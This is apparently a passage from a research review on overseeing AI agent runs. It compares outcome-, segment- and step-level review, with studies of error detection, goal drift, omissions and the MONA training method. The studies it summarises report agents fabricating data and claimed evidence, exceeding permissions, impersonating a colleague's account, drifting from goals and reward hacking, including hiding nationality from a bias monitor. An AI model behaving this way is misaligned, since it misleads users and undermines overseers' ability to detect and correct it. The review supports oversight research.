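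### Three ways to show a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its plan, its actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had three tasks running at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 produced a wrong answer. The agent's most common fault, in six attempts, was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

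The estimated ticket price is the same kind of error as the invented exchange rate in the invoice run. It appears in one line of the record, and the final total looks as precise as it would with a real price.

The other tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, and so did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log, and reading the steps more closely would not have revealed the error.

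These participants could judge the run at every level, but many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Several found the record so wordy and repetitive that it was hard to return to after doing something else.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, reviewed finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given.

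| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so the best and worst displays differ by six judgments. Each display had its own tasks, and the errors in one set may have been easier to find. People spent a third more time with the specification than with the flowchart. They also consulted the full record eight times with the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from this extra work.

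Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests how a flowchart can mislead. A box labeled "look up ticket prices" looks reasonable whether the agent found the price or guessed it. Like the summaries built from event boundaries in the film experiments, the flowchart showed what the agent had been doing but not how it had gone wrong. The list of assumptions could include the fact that the agent had guessed the price.

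The researchers wrote the displays by hand, though, and followed the agent's own account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, that list showed it as met.

### A better display, the same errors

The third study tested a design that combined the most useful features. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the full record and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new design, and two answers in each set of four were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

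Participants gave the right verdict 35 times out of 48 (73 percent) with the ordinary record and 37 times (77 percent) with the new design. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of response imply that the new design did not help participants catch more errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two additional right verdicts came from rejecting about two fewer correct answers with the new design.

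It did seem to help people reject wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance. The rise in false confidence is slightly better supported, since its 95 percent confidence interval just excludes zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside requirements made people overconfident. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Some used the web to do the whole task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use, and this may have narrowed the gap between the two displays.

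### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers might catch more errors because they can run an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an agent to write short Python functions. Each had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic tests in two, and in the other two contained a *silent defect*, an error that produces no visible sign of failure. The programmers were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

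Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so it barely helped to distinguish the two.

The researchers coded what each person did and traced how far the checking got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it (of 71) |
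|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop, 25 tasks, came between the first stage and the second. In these tasks, participants checked mostly by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In another five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

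A reviewer's activity record can therefore look thorough even when the reviewer has tested nothing that matters. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. This time difference is weaker evidence for slow, careful review than it seems, because someone who finds a defect then needs time to repair it and test the repair.

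How thorough people felt they had been was a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than how confident they felt. Of the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught, and one said the opposite. A manager deciding how far to rely on a review might learn more by asking "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than by asking "Are you sure?"

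Success also rose with programming skill. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success, which supports neither the expectation that users become good overseers through use alone nor the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Success varied most with the defect itself, from 8 percent resolved in the hardest task to 75 percent in the easiest.

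### What a visible failure does to attention

In interviews before the main study, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that a visible failure can prompt people to start checking again. One person said that catching an AI system citing a nonexistent article had reminded them to verify things. The main study tested whether such an effect lasts.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But only six people did those 11 tasks, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across the whole study, participants caught 39 percent of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after it.

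A short-lived effect would fit Newtson's finding that viewers divide a film more finely after something unexpected, provided their attention relaxes once events make sense again. A short-lived effect would also mean that reviewers are least alert when they most need to be. In the invoice run, nothing visibly fails between the invented exchange rate and the final report, so each tidy step gives the reviewer more reason to relax.

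The effect of feedback may last longer than that of a single failure. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects rose from 28 percent to 51 percent in the second round. They went beyond the automatic tests about 92 percent of the time in both rounds, but in the second their checks were more often relevant and they understood the evidence better. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested the questions might contain traps. Practice could account for some of the gain, and people who suspect a trap in an experiment may check harder than they would at work. Still, participants improved within one session, so it seems unlikely that oversight can only get worse with use.

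### Locating the decision a user objected to

Programmers in that study had one short function to search, whereas the reviewer of a long run must also work out where to look. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but nothing marked it as important. No agent acted on the evidence in 88 percent of those cases.

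*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick out the important moment for a human supervisor. Part of the benchmark, called FeedbackTrace, consists of 100 real sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The model sees each session only up to the point just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as a cleanup that deleted saved data the user needed to keep. It has to name the decision that the user should have been asked to confirm, and cite one or two passages as evidence. Human reviewers checked the reference answers, which are based on the user's objection.

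Eight models that read the original records cited at least one correct passage in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. Sun and colleagues also compared sessions by length for three of the models. These three averaged 67 percent on the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent on the longest third, where the typical record was about nine times as long. Longer records may well make the decisive passage harder to find, but the short and long records came from different sessions, and the longer sessions may have contained subtler decisions.

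A judge who is shown a step may still not see why it matters. When Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models, they found that in every case the model had received the relevant passages. Likewise, the programmers who failed to recognize evidence of a defect had produced that evidence themselves.

Organizing the record helped the models somewhat. Sun and colleagues grouped each user request with the actions and replies that belonged to it, and sorted these groups by task. All eight models then cited correct passages more often, by 3 to 12 percentage points. When the researchers removed the grouping for three models but kept the same passages and the division into tasks, the rate of correct citations fell by 4 to 12 points. Because the content stayed the same, this is good evidence that meaningful groups make a long record easier for an AI model to search. Nobody has run the corresponding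 test with people.

A supervisor who relied on such a model would also face false alarms. In a separate test, half of the sessions contained a decision worth raising with the user and half did not. One model, given the original records, flagged 90 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second, so its alarms carried almost no information. Another model, given grouped records, did best. It flagged 54 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second, so it still missed nearly half of the sessions it should have flagged.

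FeedbackTrace also selects sessions based on users' objections, so an agent's bad assumption could not qualify a session for the benchmark if the programmer never noticed it. The benchmark therefore measures how well models anticipate the problems that people notice.

### Granularity, display, effort and expertise

None of these trials randomly assigned people to judge the same runs in units of different sizes while holding everything else constant. In contrast, people in the experiments on AI-written text judged the same translations as sentences and as articles. Claude Code's plans and permission prompts differ not only in size but also in content, timing and how many of them a user sees. In the second and third studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, everyone gave one verdict on a final answer, whichever display they used. All participants in *Looks Fine to Me* judged a finished function.

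The difference between 39 and 65 percent of wrong answers caught is thus an uncertain result about display. It does not show that outcome-level judgment is better than step-level judgment, even though the flowchart showed steps and the specification focused on the result. The display with the best results also took the most time, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A reviewer with an hour for the invoice run could spend it all on one verdict or spend 90 seconds on each of forty steps. If step-level reviewers got an hour for each step, they would probably find more errors than outcome-level reviewers with an hour for the whole run, but the extra time could be the reason.

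Differences in reviewers' expertise could hide an effect of granularity or be mistaken for one. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in finding silent defects was 40 percentage points, larger than the gap between the best and worst displays. If a company gives individual steps to junior staff and final reports to senior engineers, it cannot tell from their results whether reviewing steps or reviewing final reports works better.

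The trials show that people can approve a dangerous action even when it is the only thing they have to judge. When Anthropic's testers judged dangerous commands, most of their decisions were approvals. Asking people to judge every step gives them a chance to object, but they still have to recognize the danger.

The two studies of finished work also suggest that a judgment can be divided by requirement instead of by time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' specification covered the requirements one by one, and the programmers who found silent defects usually did so by testing a particular requirement. A requirement need not match any stretch of the run. In the invoice run, "use the actual exchange rate" applies to two steps, "keep the matching tolerance at one dollar" applies to a dozen, and "check for double billing" applies to none, because the agent never did it. A reviewer who checks these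 three requirements gives three verdicts instead of one, but still has to look at the whole run for each.

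## Which problems does each level of judgment miss?

Reviewers can object only to what their unit of judgment lets them see. The table shows estimates of how well a careful judge would detect each of the four faults in the invoice run. As before, the outcome judge reads only the instruction and the report, and the step judge can see earlier steps but not later ones. "Evidence" means a study measured a similar fault, and "inference" means the estimate rests only on reasoning about the example.

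| Fault | Outcome | Segment | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented exchange rate | Likely missed: the report gives totals but no rate (evidence) | Depends on whether the judge notices one odd line among eight routine steps (inference) | Likely caught: a failed search comes just before the made-up number (inference) |
| Record deleted, then restored | Likely missed: the final records are intact (evidence) | Likely caught, along with the repair: both steps fall in one segment (inference) | Likely caught, but judged too harshly: the repair comes four steps later (inference) |
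| Growing tolerance | Likely missed: the report never mentions the tolerance (evidence) | Likely caught: the segment contains both the smallest and the largest tolerance (inference) | Likely missed: each increase is modest compared with the last (evidence) |
| No check for double billing | Depends on whether the judge compares the report with every part of the instruction (inference) | Likely missed: each segment seems complete in itself (inference) | Likely missed: there is no step to reject (evidence) |

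People judged only one of the five cases marked "evidence", the invented exchange rate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' agent estimated a ticket price in six attempts, and only three people noticed, even though everyone could open the full log. The other four cases rest on automated checks or on researchers' analysis of runs. The step column is also optimistic, because it assumes forty careful verdicts. Anthropic's testers, who approved commands one at a time, caught fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones.

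### Good results from bad methods

An agent can reach an acceptable result by a method that nobody would approve. Cao, Driouich and Thomas found violations behind many of a benchmark's successes. Each model attempted every customer-service task four times, and GPT-5 succeeded all four times on 58 percent of retail tasks and 44 percent of airline tasks. After the researchers disqualified successes with violations, no model succeeded all four times on more than 24 percent of tasks in either area, and the ranking of the models changed. *Willful Disobedience* reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned a perfect outcome score.

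An agent can also do harm that its result doesn't show. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to draft a follow-up email. It already had the contact record it needed, but it also read private customer history and searched a manager's mailbox. Anyone judging only the draft would see a well-informed email and miss the unnecessary access to private data.

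The researchers tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92 percent of runs, but it did so without exceeding its permissions in only 40 percent. All the models that completed the task in at least 90 percent of runs overstepped in 43 to 61 percent. The model that overstepped least did so in 3 percent of runs, but it completed the task in only 27 percent. Anyone choosing a model by its completion rate would therefore have picked one that often overstepped.

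These figures come from a stress test, so they do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Most of the shortcuts were unnecessary, since 86 percent of the analyzed tasks were completed by at least one run without overstepping. However, a person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 14, so some tasks may have left agents little choice.

When an agent fails its task, a judge who sees only the outcome can still miss other damage the agent did. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. An outcome judge would see that the agent never got the code but would miss the wrongly named account it left behind.

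An agent may also use a dangerous method without causing harm. In one test for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent under sustained pressure chose people to contact for a specified purpose. In all 15 runs, it made at least one search that dropped a required restriction, but it contacted ineligible people in only two. Checking only the messages would have missed the problem in the other 13 runs. Under longer pressure, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its purpose was clear and in 13 of 15 when its purpose was vague. It made faulty searches in every run under both conditions, so checking the searches would have revealed a risk that appeared in the messages only when circumstances got worse.

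### Faults within and between segments

A segment can look sound when every action in it follows sensibly from the same wrong assumption. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23. A reviewer judging the segment in which the agent wrote the pages would see competent work and miss the mistake.

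The pattern is common in the 1,184 failed runs the researchers examined. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. By around step 12, the typical run had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. Unverified assumptions caused 31 percent of the decisive errors, more than any other type.

Someone judging segments could find the agent's assumption by asking what each segment depends on. But a judge who reads mainly to follow what the agent did may miss it, much as viewers in Newtson's deletion experiment missed most of the cuts made between event boundaries.

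Other faults become clear only when a judge connects two segments. For example, the invoice agent assumed an exchange rate in one segment and accepted a 12-dollar difference in a later one. If different people judge the two segments, neither can tell that the company underpaid the supplier.

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median distance between a fault and its symptom was 67 percent of the run, so the two would often fall in different segments. In 37 of 88 runs, their model annotator placed the original fault before the step that human annotators had called decisive. Usually, an earlier plan or list of facts contained a wrong assumption, and the later step acted on it. The human annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may not be the step where the fault began.

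The problems a reviewer finds also depend on which segments they read. In the test of unauthorized shortcuts, the agents' most common violation was reading data they didn't need, which they did most often between 20 and 50 percent of the way through a run. Cao, Zeng and colleagues found that agents most often went beyond the requested task later, between 60 and 80 percent of the way through. A reviewer who checked only the final segment would miss much of the unnecessary data access.

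### Drift

Drift is a gradual departure from the task or its rules in which no single step stands out. The invoice agent raised its tolerance from 1 dollar to 20 in four increases, none of which multiplied it by more than 2.5. A judge who compares each step only with the one before sees four modest changes and misses the twentyfold increase overall. Step-level judgment can catch drift if the judge looks beyond each step and compares it with the original standard.

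Automated detectors have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 27 ways of scoring single steps. The best one ranked a drifting case above a normal one 73 percent of the time, compared with 97 to 99 percent for scores based on the whole run.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) also measured whether agents drift from their goals. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimizing carbon emissions. News articles and emails pushed them toward a competing goal, such as profit, without telling them to change. All four models drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

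Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the agent's earlier work with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, so the length of the run was not the main cause. They suspect that agents continue whatever pattern their earlier actions set, although the evidence for this was only suggestive.

Newer models resisted the same pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in seven models from 2025. They then had these models take over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Each result comes from ten simulations. A second test, in which agents ranked emergency-room patients, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the task.

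Inherited drift is especially hard to see in a single segment. Suppose one agent raises the invoice tolerance to 20 dollars and a second agent then takes over. The second agent applies the same tolerance throughout, so its segment contains no change for a judge to notice.

Departures can also appear early. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions to test whether models stop addressing users in their usual manner. The change could appear by the earliest point measured and then persist, rather than grow as the session went on. Comparing late segments with early ones would miss such a change, because the early ones already contain it. A judge would need an outside standard, such as the instruction or a fresh run.

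These measurements cover agents and automated detectors, so they don't show how often a person reading the log would notice the tolerance gradually increasing. People might be better at noticing a change in a visible number than a change in tone or purpose.

### Omissions

A step judge can reject a bad action, but the log has no entry for an action the agent failed to take. In one version of the stock simulation, agents pursued profit for a while and then had to return to reducing emissions by buying cleaner stocks and selling the polluting ones they already held. Arike and colleagues measured drift through action and through inaction separately, and found more through inaction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost none of the wrong stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones, so a judge reviewing its purchases one by one would have found little to criticize.

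Menon and colleagues saw the same behavior in newer models, which invested new money correctly but kept old holdings that no longer fit the goal.

A reviewer judging step 20 of the invoice run also can't tell whether the agent has left out the check for double billing, because the agent could still do it at step 35. To call it an omission, the reviewer has to know that the work is finished.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the first part of a coding run and predict whether the agent had passed the point of no return. Given only the task's name, the model recognized 3 percent of failures that came from ignored requirements. A judge who does not know what the task requires cannot tell what is missing. But even when given the task's main requirements, the model recognized only 22 percent of these failures.

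An outcome judge who checks the report against the instruction has a better chance of catching the problem, provided the report is honest. In 26 percent of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. Most of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. If the invoice agent had added "No duplicate bills found" to its report, an outcome judge would probably have believed that the agent had checked for duplicates.

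### Errors that the agent repairs

Step-level judgment can also flag errors that do not change the outcome. Of the 610 successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71 percent contained at least one error that the agent repaired. The benchmark scored only the final state of the computer, so these errors did not affect the score. A rule that rejected every run with a faulty step would have rejected about 430 of the 610 successes.

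Zhao and colleagues found that error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one before the point of no return in 92 percent of the successful runs and 37 percent of the failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps. A reviewer who penalizes the invoice agent for deleting a record but gives it no credit for restoring it ignores behavior that a developer probably wants to keep.

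People can blame an error that the agents later repaired, even when they can see the whole run. In 11 of the 88 runs with human labels, Wang and colleagues placed the original fault after the step that people had blamed. When they checked these cases by hand, they found that in most of them the agents had repaired the blamed error and a different fault had caused the failure.

*DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of turning a run into feedback for a second attempt. A language model wrote all the feedback in the table. For step-by-step feedback, it judged each action from what had come before, without seeing the action's result. For whole-run feedback, it judged the actions after reading the whole run. In the nested method, it grouped steps into subtasks and marked an early problem as solved only if later steps showed that the agent had solved it. The table shows the percentage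 of command-line tasks that four agents completed.

| | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 44.6 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| After step-by-step feedback | 42.7 | 65.4 | 73.0 | 46.8 |
| After whole-run feedback | 44.6 | 62.1 | 73.0 | 47.9 |
| After nested feedback | 52.4 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 50.9 |

Step-by-step and whole-run feedback did about equally well, so seeing later events gave no consistent advantage by itself. Nested feedback did better than both with every agent, but it also preserved useful commands and listed unfinished work, so the gain does not come only from recognizing repairs. The experiment involved no human judges.

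### Judging earlier steps after seeing the end

Knowing how a run ended helps people find out why it went wrong. Zhao and colleagues' annotators read complete runs before identifying the decisive error. Two people labeled each failed run and agreed closely (kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels). However, both started from a draft by the same language model, which may have increased their agreement.

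Judging without hindsight was much harder. The model that read only the first part of each run detected at most 29 percent of the runs that had already passed the point of no return, and it warned of fewer than 9 percent of failures in advance. Of the alarms it raised, 82 percent were correct. This compares human annotators with a model, so hindsight may not explain the whole difference.

Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look careless. Suppose the invoice agent had looked up and used an official exchange rate that the bank corrected the next day. The totals would have been wrong, but the agent could not have known. Lewis and Simmons found that people rate decisions partly by what happens next, which suggests that a reviewer who knew about the correction would judge the step more harshly.

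A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake. If the invented rate of 1.10 had happened to be correct, one who knew that every total was right might have excused the agent for inventing it. The agent would still have been at fault for using a number without a source and leaving it out of the report.

"Did this step cause the failure?" and "Was this step reasonable given what the agent knew?" are separate questions. Knowing the ending helps a reviewer answer the first. For the second, the reviewer could record a verdict before reading on, then add what the later steps reveal without erasing the original verdict.

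### Plans in which every step looks reasonable

An agent may learn a plan whose steps all pass inspection but together defeat the purpose of the task. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the system's designers would not want. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the undesired gain requires at least two steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method that removes the incentive for such plans even if the overseer cannot recognize them.

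In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ

where *t* is the last step. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later terms. The agent learns only from the step's immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be:

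credit for step *i* = immediate reward + approval

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which is scored on how well it passes those tests. Thorough tests score 0.9 and simplistic ones 0.8. The program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the simplistic ones. Ordinary training credits the tests with the sum of both scores, which is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for simplistic ones, so the agent learns to write simplistic tests. MONA credits the tests with only their own score, 0.9 or 0.8, so the agent learns to write thorough ones.

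The invoice agent could learn a similar plan if its developer rewarded it for leaving few invoices unmatched. The agent would loosen the tolerance early and add a plausible note about rounding, because the looser tolerance would raise its score later. MONA would reinforce the loosening only if the overseer approved of it as a step.

Process supervision, which also gives feedback on steps, does not prevent this by itself. In all three of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training and MONA received the same feedback on each step. They differed only in whether earlier steps received credit from later ones.

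The first experiment used the programming task. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but simplistic, and programs that scored well on them. MONA scored lower during training but produced better programs, as measured by separate tests the agent had not written.

In the second, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on its rewrite. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalize, and a person checking the rewrite would have found every figure correct. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the accuracy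 of the model's decisions fell sharply. The MONA-trained model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzed the released data from a neural-network version of the game. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of games. After training with MONA, it never did this, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9 percent of games.

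These experiments show that the method can work, but the researchers designed all three around a known trick. The two with language models had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

A drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it will not learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer cannot see why the strategy's first steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder until it helped win the game. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered limited enough for developers to find and correct most reward hacking.

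The quality of the approval also matters. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with a model that had learned to predict good behavior. With the best version, the agent still did no reward hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to insufficient training. The test used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it is weak evidence of how well learned approval could eventually work.

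Judging steps in hindsight can remove this protection. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because summaries that did so led to better-scoring decisions. To remove the incentive, the overseer has to judge whether a step *seems* wise without seeing what it achieves. This conflicts with Liang et al.'s (2025) proposal to show overseers simulated consequences so that an agent gains less from telling people what they want to hear. Hindsight may therefore make a single misleading step less rewarding but restore the incentive to mislead through a plan of several steps.

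### Training that makes errors more convincing

MONA does not stop an agent from deceiving the overseer within one step. In the programming task, for instance, the agent could write a program that just recognizes the test questions and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still has an incentive to make a rater believe its action will turn out well. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with other ways of detecting bad steps.

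The problem affects any training that rewards human approval, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a wrong answer persuades the reviewer, training reinforces it just as it would a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (Wen et al., 2024) among the work that has demonstrated such behavior in language models.

Training can make reviewers less effective even if the model never becomes better at persuading them. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, ten obviously wrong and ten convincing, and reviewers reject only the obvious ones. If training removes eight of the obvious errors but none of the convincing ones, 12 errors remain, and reviewers catch two. The share of errors they catch has fallen from 50 to 17 percent, although they are as careful as before.

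Training on judgments at any level can select for the errors that those judgments miss. Training on outcome verdicts leaves in place bad methods that produce plausible reports, and training on step verdicts leaves the omissions and gradual changes that step judges overlook. A developer who measured, before training, how well reviewers catch errors would need to measure it again afterward, using errors from the newly trained model.

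## Where should the boundaries go, and how can the choice be tested?

Segment-level judgment depends on where segments begin and end. A person who judges the matching segment of the invoice run sees the agent delete a record at step 15 and restore it at step 19. If a boundary fell after step 16, the deletion and the restoration would be in separate segments, and each would look unexplained. The table lists seven ways to place the boundaries and the effect of each on the invoice run.

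| Where to cut | Result in the invoice run |
|---|---|
| At equal lengths | Five segments of eight steps, with the deletion in one and the repair in the next |
| At user turns | One segment of forty steps, because the user makes only one request |
| At log events, such as a change of tool | Many short segments or a few long ones, depending on the rule |
| Where an AI model finds a change of goal | Probably close to the five natural segments, perhaps with extra cuts |
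| Where the agent declares a boundary | Wherever the agent announces something new |
| Where observers agree | The few places where most people would cut |
| Before irreversible actions | No cut during the run, but a stop before the company pays its suppliers |

### Fixed rules

Segments of equal length are the easiest to produce, and they give every reviewer the same amount to read. But their boundaries don't depend on what the agent is doing. A reviewer who received only steps 25 to 32 would see the agent's tolerance reach $20 without seeing that it started at $1.

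User turns divide a conversation at points that a person chose. To train a critic, a model that predicts whether a coding agent's work succeeded, Wang and colleagues split 38,241 conversations wherever the user made a request, which gave about four segments per conversation. The user's next message after a segment often shows whether the work in it was satisfactory. The researchers could also trace some of the code to the segment that produced it. If an agent writes 200 lines in one segment and 150 remain in the final version, that segment's "code survival" is 75 percent. Whether developers merged the code is a cruder measure, because every contributing segment gets the same label, even one whose code a later segment replaced.

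However, user turns cannot divide the work done between one request and the next, so judging the invoice run by user turn would be the same as judging it at the outcome level.

Cutting at log events uses information that software already records, but in very general terms. In *AgentPProf*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined three runs in which an agent tried to set up a server for shared code and got stuck on logging in. In the log, 102 of the 105 login-related operations were labeled simply "run", as were 97 unrelated operations. A rule based only on these labels could not be used to find where the login problem began or ended.

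### Changes of goal

To find those changes, AgentPProf has a language model read a run, mark each point where the agent takes on a different responsibility, and name the stretches on either side. The model then looks for smaller changes within each stretch, and stops when a stretch looks like one coherent piece of work. In one of the server runs, it named one stretch "build deployment system", and within it found "deploy branches" and "diagnose authentication". The resulting events are nested, like the coarse and fine units people mark in films.

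Zheng and colleagues compared these segments with 2,948 stages that annotators had marked in 405 coding runs. Under the guidelines in *CodeTracer* (2026), the annotators received the task description, a correct solution and access to the agent's working environment. They marked a new stage when an agent returned to an earlier kind of work, such as inspecting files after a failed repair.

On a scale from 0 to 1, AgentPProf scored 0.764 for grouping steps the way people did, while grouping them by type of action scored 0.541. AgentPProf scored only 0.480 for cutting at exactly the same places as people. A cut that is one step off counts as a miss on the exact measure but barely affects the grouping. The comparison does not include how often two people would cut these runs at the same steps, which is needed to judge how good 0.480 is.

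Most of the remaining disagreement came from the model splitting stages that humans had kept whole. These extra cuts keep each piece coherent, but they add verdicts and can separate a mistake from its repair. Segment size also varied under the same instruction. On desktop tasks, the model's segments were coarser than the human ones, and the grouping score fell to 0.448.

Segmenting all 405 coding runs took 37 minutes, so the time needed is unlikely to stop a developer from using such a method. It is less clear whether the segments help a judge find faults. Zheng and colleagues had an AI judge rank the steps of 220 faulty runs by how likely they were to be wrong. The judge scored 0.502 (where 1 is a perfect ranking) when it read everything. Choosing up to five groups of steps to read cut its reading by nearly half but lowered its score to 0.455.

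People also agree less about an agent's purpose than about what it visibly did. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers annotated 32 runs in which agents worked on software with a visual interface. They agreed in every run on whether the agent had looked at the relevant behavior on the screen, but less often on the stage of the work, especially on what counted as interpretation or diagnosis. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three AI models also disagreed when they labeled the same 523 stretches of agents' runs. All three chose the same action and sub-action for 330 of them, and they agreed more on broad actions than on finer ones. A boundary based on the agent's goal may be more useful to a reviewer than one based on a visible event, but people will probably place it less consistently.

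### Boundaries that the agent declares

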